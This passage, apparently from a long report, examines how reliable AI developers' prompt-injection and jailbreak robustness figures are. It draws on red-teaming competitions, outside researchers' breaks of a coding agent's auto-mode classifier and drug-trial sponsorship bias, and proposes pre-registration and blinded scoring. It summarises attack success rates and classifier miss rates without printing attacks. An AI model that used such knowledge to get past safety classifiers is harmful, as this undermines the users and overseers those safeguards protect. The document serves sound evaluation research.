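Outside tests also support some of developers' claims, especially about which models are harder to attack. The best evidence comes from public competitions, where hundreds of people attack many models under the same rules.

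The largest of these tests took place in March and April 2025, so its models are long out of date. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. They broke every model in every scenario, but some models were much harder to break than others. In Gray Swan's summary of the results (2025), three Anthropic models had the lowest attack success rates, at 1.47%, 1.61% and 1.85%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o at 2.41%. Meta's Llama 3.3 had the highest, at 6.49%. Participants therefore needed about 68 conversations for each success against the strongest model and about 15 against the weakest.

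An Anthropic model came first again in the competition that Gray Swan held later that year, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.5%, compared with 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Claude and GPT models were clearly more robust than the rest.

Sponsors' influence probably doesn't explain that ranking. The companies helped design the scenarios, but each participant saw the models under random names and so could not easily favor a sponsor's model. Meta supplied 11 of the paper's authors, more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but its model did worse than theirs. Most models also faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

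Two competitions in which Anthropic's own staff did not write the attacks support its claim that Claude is harder to attack than its rivals, but the size of Claude's lead is much less certain. On the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten to fifteen times as easy to attack as Opus 5. In the Trajectory Labs test, without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Sol at about 200 times Claude's average rate, but that ratio depends on what seem to be two successful attacks against Claude. A third success would have lowered it to about 140.

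Developers and outsiders also agree that indirect attacks, which reach the model through outside content, succeed more often than direct ones. OpenAI reported this for its own models, and in the 2025 challenge 27.1% of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 5.7% of direct ones.

Some outside evidence also suggests that models improve between generations. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 attacks from their competition against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relative reduction of 64%. The comparison favours the new model because some of the attacks were chosen for having beaten the old one, but the possible size of this effect can be calculated.

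The team selected at most 9 attacks for each model in each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 of the 2,679 were selected for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the worst case, all 369 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. The success rate on the other 2,310 attacks would then be about 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is still a reduction of roughly 49%. Participants could also adapt attacks from one model to another, so some of those 2,310 may have begun as attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much of the improvement is probably real.

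Absolute rates don't show the same agreement, because they depend on how a competition is designed and scored. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes. Participants could try an attack privately before asking for a verdict, so there were about 272,000 attempts but only about 68,000 formal submissions. Dividing by attempts gives a success rate of 3.2%, and dividing by submissions gives 12.8%. The team used attempts, and it warns readers not to treat the absolute rates as a measure of security in real use. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke.

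Judging can also bias a competition's results. In the 2025 challenge, automated judges gave the first verdict and staff of the UK institute reviewed appeals. Participants had an incentive to appeal when a judge rejected their attack but not when it wrongly accepted one, so appeals would tend to raise the measured rate, much as a developer that investigates only its model's failures tends to lower it.

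Developers still had some control over what was published. At the companies' request, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models in the 2025 challenge. Those models' rates ranged from 2.99% to 4.64%, in the middle of the table, so withholding the names doesn't seem to have hidden unusually bad results. But outsiders can't compare those seven results with what the developers said about the same models.

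OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025, and both published their findings that August. In OpenAI's tests, its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better than Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Such an exchange lets a knowledgeable critic check each company's claims, but the critic is a competitor using tests it designed while building its own models.

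Competitions have since become more frequent. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan repeated its prompt injection competition several times in 2026, most recently in August. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a public bounty for attacks on complete agent products. That should make it easier to compare outsiders' results with developers' own while the models are still in use.

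### What outsiders gain from a break

Outsiders often have the opposite incentive to developers, because they benefit from a high attack success rate. The 2025 challenge paid out $171,800 in prizes, mostly for successful attacks, and offered its ten best attackers fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. Gray Swan sells security services to companies and works with AI developers to secure their models, so it gains when people take attacks seriously. But its ties to those developers also give it a reason to favor low rates, and the terms on which developers pay outside testers raise further questions.

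Security companies can also make a result sound worse than it is, which helps them sell protection. Rehberger used different attacks from those in the test that Anthropic had commissioned, so his result doesn't contradict that test. But Security Arsenal's *Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a guide to detecting and preventing such attacks that appeared the day after his post, says that his result "directly contradicts" it.

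Independent researchers gain attention and a reputation from a successful attack, and very little from an unsuccessful one. Suppose 100 people attack auto mode, and only the ten who succeed publish their results. Readers see ten posts with success rates of 60% or 80% and nothing from the other 90. They would see the same posts if only ten people had tried and all had succeeded. Rehberger's 10 successes in 15 runs therefore measure how well his finished attack works, and can't be used to estimate how often attackers in general get past auto mode.

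Some findings don't include a failure rate. In an AI Now Institute *Exploit Brief*, researchers demonstrated an attack that runs code through Claude Code in auto mode, with models including Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and through Codex with GPT-5.5. If others can reproduce it, a single working demonstration proves that the weakness exists and disproves any claim that the system can't be broken, whatever the researchers' motives. But it doesn't show how often the attack works, which could be nearly every time or once in a thousand tries, or how many other attacks would work.

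Outsiders' incentives are less of a problem when they report a break than developers' incentives are when they report a low failure rate, because a break can be checked. Anthropic can rerun Rehberger's attack and see whether it works, but nobody can rerun the attacks that a developer didn't think of. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about their own field, where the best evidence that testing can give for a defence is that researchers tried hard to break it and failed.

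Testing a relative reduction requires success rates for both models, but Rehberger reported them only for Opus 5. If his attack works 67% of the time on both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, Opus 5 is no improvement against it. If it works nearly every time on Opus 4.8, Opus 5 is somewhat better. Neither result would show whether Anthropic's 88% reduction holds for other attacks. Testing that would require running a large and varied set of new attacks against both models.

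## What do company-sponsored drug trials show about tests run by an interested party?

Outsiders have re-tested too few AI systems to show how often developers report failure rates that are too low for their own models. Medicine has a much longer record, because drug companies have paid for trials of their own products for decades. In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) counts hundreds of studies since the mid-1990s on how industry funding affects research.

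According to Sismondo, drug companies and their subcontractors design, organise, analyse and write up most of the trials the companies sponsor, even when the listed authors include independent researchers. An AI developer that chooses the scenarios, runs the attacks and publishes the results is in much the same position.

### How much does a sponsor shift the result?

In the standard summary, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that a drug or device worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

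The usual signs of poor research did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as independent ones, and were better at concealing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the sponsor's advantage comes from how people write up the findings.

Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 of the most cited trials. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of the 106 funded jointly by industry and others (80%). These percentages are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because trials without industry money have no sponsor's product to favour and so can't provide a baseline, and because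 successful treatments probably attract more citations than failures. Siena and colleagues also say that their results don't necessarily prove bias.

### When rivals test the same two drugs

A claim that one AI model is more robust than another most resembles a head-to-head trial, which compares two competing drugs, often with funding from one of their manufacturers. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected such trials of newer antipsychotics, which doctors use to treat schizophrenia. The researchers masked the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials. Two doctors who did not know who had paid for each trial then judged which drug came out ahead, and in 27 of the 30 they picked the sponsor's drug.

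Eli Lilly, which then sold olanzapine as Zyprexa, and Janssen, which sold risperidone as Risperdal, both sponsored trials comparing the two drugs, and the results contradicted one another. According to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company’s Treatments*, all five of Lilly's trials found Zyprexa superior, while three of Janssen's four found Risperdal superior. Heres and colleagues wrote that it appeared that "whichever company sponsors the trial produces the better antipsychotic drug".

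The pattern also appears in trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) covers 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug, usually another statin. Among the 95 trials funded by industry, the odds of a result favouring the test drug, usually the newer statin, were about 20 times as high when that drug's maker had funded the trial. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 93, so the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain.

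Suppose the test drug wins 20% of the trials that other companies fund, which is odds of 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 20 raises those odds to 5 to 1, so the drug would win about 83% of the trials its own maker funds. That is about four times as often, not 20 times. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to win rates of 52% and 96%.

Bero and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared all the industry-funded trials with the rest. In a head-to-head trial, the direction of any bias depends on which of the two drugs the sponsor sells. Either drug's maker might have paid for an industry-funded trial, so the biases can cancel out when these trials are grouped together.

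*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs but had different sponsors. Drug Discovery News reports that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer had sponsored the trial. ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. This example is much weaker evidence than the overall result because, with so few trials in the second group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight.

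### How a trial can favour its sponsor without false data

Sponsors sometimes misreport results outright. Sismondo cites lawsuit documents showing that employees of Forest Laboratories published conclusions about the antidepressant citalopram that the trial data could not support. But a sponsor can also get a favorable result without false data. Heres and colleagues searched the full trial reports for anything that could have helped the sponsor's drug. Most of what they found was subtle, and they did not think the sponsors had set out to mislead anyone. They also acknowledged that only repeating a trial could show whether a particular choice had changed its result.

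One such choice is the dose of the rival drug. High doses of risperidone increase the risk of movement disorders without working any better. Some of the manufacturer's own trials used 2 to 6 mg a day, but competitors consistently used more, and some trials allowed up to 12 mg. Trials comparing other drugs with olanzapine often capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose.

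A model's settings in attack testing are like the dose in a drug trial. Turning thinking on raised Opus 4.8's failure rate in the browser test by about three quarters, so a competitor could have made the model look much worse by choosing that mode. In the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol ran at maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models ran at a lower level. Nobody has published Sol's results at other levels, so it is unclear whether maximum effort helped or hurt it. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to recommend a dose for its own drug, and AI developers could similarly ask each other for recommended settings.

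The choice of patients can also bias a trial against a rival drug. Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when several newer antipsychotics entered trials against it, so some of the available patients had already tried it without success. Researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded these patients. A trial that includes many of them makes the older drug look worse than it is. A test set made up of attacks that beat an old model has the same flaw, and can show a 90% reduction in failure rate from the old model to a new one that is equally robust.

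Sponsors can also choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites an overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Anthropic likewise calculated Opus 5's 88% reduction against one of its own earlier models, Opus 4.8. That comparison is sensible for customers upgrading from Opus 4.8, but customers switching from Sonnet 5 would get a model that did worse in the same test.

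The choice of outcome also matters. Of the 192 statin trials, 189 measured only surrogates such as cholesterol levels, not heart attacks or deaths. An attack success rate in a simulated inbox is also a surrogate, because customers care about harm to real users.

When a trial has several outcomes, the sponsor can emphasise the favourable ones. AI developers could do the same with their test results. Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark and in the computer-use test, but worse in the coding and browser tests. Anthropic published all four results, but if rival companies owned the two models, each could publish only the two that favoured its own model, and both reports would be accurate.

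Doctors who rate patients' symptoms may favour the sponsor's drug if they can guess who is taking it. In an analysis published by ProMarket, sponsorship bias was larger for drugs with more distinctive side effects, which can reveal the treatment even in a blinded trial. Similarly, people who grade jailbreaks for a developer may be able to recognise its models by their style.

### Trials that never reached the journals

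Selective publication is easier to measure than most of these mechanisms, at least in the United States, because a company that wants approval for a new drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with what had appeared in journals.

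| FDA's assessment | Trials | Published accurately | Published as positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. According to the FDA, 38 of the 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs also appeared 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the negative trials, the journals had rejected them, or both.

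*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which covers 105 antidepressant trials including these 74, identifies ten negative trials that became positive in print because the published article omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 23 of the 74 had appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and those articles rarely gave each trial's result on the original question.

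Averaging results could also obscure a model's weakness. Mythos 5's mean attack success rate across Anthropic's coding, computer-use and browser tests is 10.3%, but nearly a third of the browser attacks succeeded. Anthropic reported the three results separately.

Selective publication can also create a reduction out of chance variation. Suppose two models both fail 10% of the time, and a developer compares them in many tests, each with 100 independent attacks per model. The standard deviation of each measured rate is

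√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 3 percentage points,

and that of the difference between the two rates is 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. If the developer publishes only the tests in which the new model did better, the average published difference is about 0.8 × 4.2 = 3.4 points. The published rates will then average about 11.7% for the old model and 8.3% for the new one, a 29% reduction between two equally robust models.

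Selecting lucky results has less effect in larger tests. With 1,290 attempts per model, as in Anthropic's browser test, it would produce a false reduction of about 9%, or 26% if the ten attempts in each environment always succeed or fail together, so it can't explain a reduction of 88%. Selecting among tests that measure different things could have a much larger effect, as the comparison between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 suggests.

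Reporting of antidepressant trials has improved since Turner and colleagues' first study. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials accurately (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the newer drugs' effect about half as much. New rules on registering trials and reporting their results took effect in the meantime and may explain the improvement, although the sample is small.

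### What if the sponsor's drug really is better?

Company-sponsored drug trials may have positive results more often partly because companies test drugs they have good reason to think will work. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes a study led by Florence Bourgeois in which 85% of industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 50% of government-funded ones. The industry-funded trials tended to be at a later stage, when researchers already know more about whether a drug works, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

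Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, checked whether sponsored trials exaggerated the effects of statins. They combined 183 trials, 146 of them industry-sponsored, and adjusted for the drug and dose each group of patients received. On average, sponsorship was associated with an extra fall in LDL cholesterol of only 1.77 mg/dL. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, ran from a fall 11.12 mg/dL larger to one 7.66 mg/dL smaller. They found no evidence of sponsorship bias, but the interval is too wide to rule it out.

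This doesn't necessarily contradict Bero and colleagues, who counted how often results favored the sponsor's drug but didn't measure whether trials exaggerated its effect. A company that tests a high dose of its own statin against a low dose of a rival's will usually get a favorable result, even if it measures both effects correctly. Companies also choose which drugs to compare theirs with. AstraZeneca funded every head-to-head trial of its newer statin, rosuvastatin, against Pfizer's atorvastatin, while Pfizer funded most of the trials of atorvastatin against earlier statins.

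The same could be true of attack success rates. Anthropic's figures of 31.5% and 3.70% may be exactly right for the 129 environments in its browser test, and the company may have influenced the results only by choosing the environments and which model to compare. In that case, an auditor who rescored every attempt would find no errors.

The type of outcome may also matter. Measuring cholesterol in a laboratory leaves little room for judgement, whereas psychiatric trials, where Oostrom found a large effect of sponsorship on results for the same drugs, depend heavily on symptom ratings. If this explains the different findings, a developer's browser test, which a program can score, deserves more trust than its jailbreak tests. But the two groups of trials differ in other ways. Bero and colleagues also found that well-blinded statin trials were less likely to favour the test drug, which is hard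 to explain if cholesterol results are immune to bias.

Sponsored studies don't always report larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found smaller effects in the industry-sponsored animal studies. Even so, 18 of those 19 studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 without industry sponsorship.

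A better drug can explain why one company keeps winning, but not why Lilly and Janssen each usually won its own trials comparing the same two drugs. Real improvement more plausibly explains differences between generations of AI models, because developers train new models to resist attacks that worked on old ones. The outside competition results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also point to real improvement.

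### Where attack testing differs from a drug trial

Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because a regulator had seen them all. No comparable public record lists every attack test that AI developers have run, so nobody can say what share of the tests with unfavourable results appeared in a system card. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests and Anthropic retired a benchmark because recent models did so well on them. That is a good reason to drop a test, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer has also dropped tests on which its model did badly.

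Drug companies also publish more about their methods. In Siena and colleagues' sample, 92% of the 303 trials funded only by industry had a full protocol available. Anthropic's card doesn't identify who employed the red-teamers in its browser test. Drug companies are much less open with their data, which were readily available for only one of the 303 trials. AI developers have a better excuse for secrecy, because publishing working attacks would help criminals and could let future models train on the test.

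An antidepressant that worked in a trial should still work years later, because depression doesn't adapt to new drugs, but an attack success rate can be out of date as soon as someone finds a new technique. Bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they can't read about a treatment and look for a way around it, as attackers can. A developer can also train a model on attacks like those in the test to improve its results, which is impossible with a pill.

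The amount of bias found in medicine is a poor guide to how far a developer's figures might be off. Selective publication in journals exaggerated the effect of antidepressants by 32%, but it would be wrong to discount a developer's 88% reduction by the same proportion, because the error could be much smaller or much larger. When CAISI switched from existing attacks to new ones, the success rate against an unchanged model rose from 11% to 81%, a far larger change than in the antidepressant results.

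In other ways, attack tests are easier to check than drug trials. A tester can run the same attack against two models and repeat it hundreds of times, while a drug trial needs many patients and often takes months. If two AI developers reached opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, an outsider with access to the models and the attacks could probably find out why within days.

AI developers also have a stronger reason than drug companies to look for weaknesses. A drug company can't alter a molecule after a bad late-stage trial, and it may lose the product. A developer that finds a successful attack before release can retrain the model or add a safeguard, and if it misses the attack, its customers may lose data. This makes it more believable that developers search hard for attacks, but it gives them no reason to publish what they find. A developer can fix the weaknesses and report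 only the lower failure rate it measures afterwards. Anthropic could have done that with Apollo's test of auto mode, but it published the classifier's miss rates from both before and after the fix.

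## What would pre-registration, held-out attacks and blinded scoring change?

In Anthropic's coding test, the reduction in successful attacks from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 ranged from 43% to 98%, depending on the settings and on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic published the results behind all eight comparisons. A developer that published only one could pick it after seeing the results, and readers couldn't tell. Pre-registration prevents this by having the developer write a test plan that names the one comparison that will decide the question. The plan is time-stamped before the results are known.

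A developer can also train or tune its model on the test. Held-out attacks address this problem. If the developer has never seen the attacks, it can't fix the specific weaknesses they exploit in advance.

Blinded scoring would reduce bias from the judge's expectations. A judge who knows that an ambiguous answer came from the new, supposedly safer model may read it more generously.

Medicine and psychology have long experience with registration and blinding, but no close equivalent of held-out attacks.

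### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

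Registration forced researchers to name their main outcome before they had results. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome showed a significant benefit. If the researchers had been able to make one of those measures the main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, about the same share as before 2000.

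The comparison is suggestive, but it can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found some rival explanations unconvincing. Researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry funding or donated drugs, which should have favoured positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become directly involved in far more of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their data can't establish a cause, and warn that their conclusions may not apply to industry-sponsored trials, which are the closest match to a developer testing its own model.

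### Psychology's registered reports

A registered report goes further than ordinary pre-registration because the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone collects data. Researchers therefore don't need to hunt for a positive result to get published. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the format began in 2013 and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

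Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 44% of registered reports in psychology, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* describes their study and two others that found smaller gaps. Toth and colleagues found positive results in 48% of pre-registered studies and 66% of others, and Schäfer and Schwarz found 64% and 79%. Both counted registered reports among the pre-registered studies. The paper's own comparison of pre-registered psychology studies with similar unregistered ones found no such difference.

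None of these studies assigned researchers to a format at random. Psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format had no effect. Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with guaranteed publication, so Scheel and colleagues' result can't show how much each contributes. The weaker record of ordinary pre-registration suggests that the guarantee matters, and a developer that files a plan but can still withhold the result doesn't provide one.

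### Assessors who know who got the treatment

Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors both rated the same outcome. According to *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives a 95% confidence interval that corresponds to an exaggeration of 4% to 57%.

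Those figures are for yes-or-no outcomes that require judgement. In a separate analysis that pooled subjective and objective outcomes, lack of blinding made almost no difference on average. Blinding should therefore matter more for jailbreak answers than for a browser test that a program scores.

Blinding matters most when the models being compared have similar failure rates. Suppose a blinded judge would find that 10% of jailbreaks succeed against both an old and a new model. If an unblinded judge lowered the new model's odds of a recorded success by 36%, its measured rate would be 6.6%, and the developer would report a 34% reduction even though the models were equally robust. But if the true rate fell from 10% to 1%, the same bias would only raise the reported reduction from 90% to 94%.

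Nobody has shown that the 36% figure applies to judges of AI models, and even in medicine it can't serve as a standard correction. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concludes that the direction and size of the bias from a lack of blinding are unpredictable. There is better evidence that the bias exists. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence from comparing assessors within the same trial as moderately certain, and the evidence from comparing different trials as less certain.

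### A registered and blinded test of AI models

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) publicly pre-registered his plan for a set of AI safety tests and used automated, blinded scoring. He calls pre-registration virtually non-existent in AI safety testing. He tested six leading models on their own and in three scaffolds, using benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and needless refusals. A scaffold is software that wraps around a model and organises its work, for instance by splitting a task among several copies.

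The main study produced 60,112 scored evaluations. Two scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than the two-point margin that Gringras had registered as negligible. The third, which splits up the question, lowered them by 7.3 percentage points.

If Gringras had identified refusals by keywords instead of using a model judge, he would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings (those he hadn't planned to test). A researcher who ran both scorers and then chose between them could have reported very different results from the same responses.

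Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended versions of the same questions also raised measured safety, by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 points on sycophancy. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so these gaps reflect the change in scoring as well as format and don't show that the models became safer. He fixed the design of this experiment before running it, but he thought of it after seeing his main results and labels it exploratory.

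A registered plan can still be flawed. Gringras discovered that questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy didn't measure it, so he added a replacement in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control. He also disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, had built most of the test software. He repeated the main analysis without Opus and asked for an independent team to replicate the study. The study shows that a large safety test can be both registered and blinded, but it contains no attacks, so it can't show how much registration would change an attack success rate.

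### What the held-out attacks showed about auto mode

Held-out attacks can help show whether a fix works beyond the attacks it was designed to stop. When Apollo Research re-tested Claude Code's auto mode after Anthropic had strengthened the mode's classifier against some of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those rates combine attacks Anthropic had seen with attacks it hadn't, so part of the improvement could come from fixes that work only on the attacks it had seen.

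On the held-out attacks alone, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic did not publish the miss rates for this set, but they are related. If the old version missed a share *m* of the held-out attacks, the new version missed

0.5*m* + 0.02(1 − *m*).

| Held-out attacks missed before | Missed after | Relative reduction |
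|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.9% | 2% |
| 12% | 7.8% | 35% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 42% |
| 30% | 16.4% | 45% |

If the old miss rate on the held-out attacks was also 12%, the fix reduced misses by about 35%, less than the combined 42%. The reduction can't reach 50% for any starting rate, and if the starting rate was below about 4%, the fix would have done more harm than good. Anthropic's conclusion that the improvement extends to new attacks is reasonable, but the size of the improvement on those attacks is unknown.

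Apollo also wrote both sets, so the held-out attacks probably resembled the ones Anthropic had studied. Held-out attacks are not necessarily strong or unusual. Anthropic had seen neither Trajectory Labs' attacks nor Rehberger's, but only Rehberger's got past auto mode.

### Who records a plan?

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a general procedure for registering AI tests. It has six phases: setting goals, designing the test, planning the project, collecting data, analysing them and drawing conclusions. The tester files a time-stamped plan before collecting data and adds a final report after drawing conclusions. The plan can stay private or go only to a trusted third party, which suits tests that contain working attacks. Testers may depart from the plan if they explain why.

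Carro and colleagues complain that recent system cards give very little information about why developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out. Readers would learn both from a registered plan, at least for the tests it covered.

There are almost no public records of such plans. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined information about 635 AI benchmarks from several databases, and the field for a link to a pre-registration was empty for every one. Some tests may still have been registered, since the field is new and Reuel and colleagues leave planning commitments to separate registries. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it uses pre-registration, according to Carro and colleagues. But someone looking up a benchmark score has no easy way to find out whether a plan existed.

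### Running the test on the next model

Registration works in a drug trial because the data don't exist yet. With an AI model that is already out, a researcher can run the same questions thousands of times before filing a plan. To address this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers develop a procedure on current models, register it, and then run the decisive test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

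They tried this with two tasks in which the true answer was known and any apparent effect was false. In one, models had to spot AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, which people had presumably written. In the other, models had to say which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, a set-up that produced a false effect on one model did not do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases (74%) in the first task and 32 of 44 (73%) in the second.

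Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of seven set-ups that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 42% to 99.6%.

Luck probably explains many of the false effects in the calorie task. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect when a model picked the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model answering at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time and miss it on a repeat about 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. The proposal still helps, because a repeat exposes lucky results as well as deliberate ones. But the experiment is weaker evidence about skilful manipulation than it seems from the percentages alone.

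For attack tests, the proposal works best when a developer compares its model with a rival's next release. It works less well for the developer's own next model, because the developer can train on the registered test before anyone else sees the model. The proposal could also help in choosing a judge. If the plan named as judge the first suitable model that another company released after registration, the developer couldn't have tuned its answers to that judge.

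### A registered comparison, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model resists prompt injection better than its old one. A registered and masked comparison could run like this:

1. The developer chooses one primary measure, such as the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeds, with thinking on and safeguards off. It names the two models and lists every other measure as secondary.
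2. An outside tester writes the scenarios, keeps them from the developer and fixes their number. If the old model fails in 40% of scenarios and the new one in 10%, the reduction is 75%. With 40 scenarios, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 91%. With 300, it runs from about 64% to 83%.
3. The plan gives the attackers the same hours, computing budget and access for each model. Half of them start with the old model and half with the new one, under code names.
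4. The plan says when testing stops. If the developer checked for a significant difference after each of five equal batches and stopped as soon as it found one, two equally robust models would appear to differ about 14% of the time instead of 5%.
5. The plan names the judge, its exact version and its instructions, and says how to treat unclear answers. People label a sample from each model, so that readers can see the judge's error rates for both.
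6. The developer publishes a hash of the plan, a short code that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the plan from it.
7. After the attacks, someone who won't score them removes the model names, shuffles the outputs and gives each a random number. The judge scores them all before anyone reveals which model produced which.
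8. The developer publishes the primary result first, then every secondary result, abandoned run and departure from the plan. It also publishes the plan, so that anyone can recalculate the hash.

Researchers already use most of these practices. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) recorded a hash of its plan and kept the test data sealed until the plan was final. The software behind *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) stopped whenever a provider returned a different model version from the registered one. Keeping the judge model's version fixed also matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that scores changed between versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral judges, and not all in the same direction. That paper also lists every test the project ran, including the failures.

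A developer could get around the hash by publishing hashes of ten different plans and later revealing only the one that gave the best result. A public registry would prevent this by showing how many plans the developer had filed and requiring a result for each. The developer should also hash the scenarios in a separate file, so that it can release the plan without helping attackers.

These steps don't make the attacks strong or the scenarios realistic. A developer could pre-register a test with weak attacks, follow the plan exactly and report a very low failure rate.

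### Can a plan cover attackers who improvise?

A pre-registered plan for red-teaming only has to fix the conditions of the test. Nobody can write down in advance what a creative red-teamer will try, and a fixed list of attacks would bring back the problems of static test sets. In trials of talking therapies, researchers likewise decide in advance on the number of sessions and the outcome they will measure, while therapists still improvise.

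Attackers may also discover something the plan didn't foresee, such as the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Testers can still pursue such a discovery after registering a plan, but they report it separately as exploratory, so readers know that the registered rate wasn't designed to capture it.

### When a model's style gives it away

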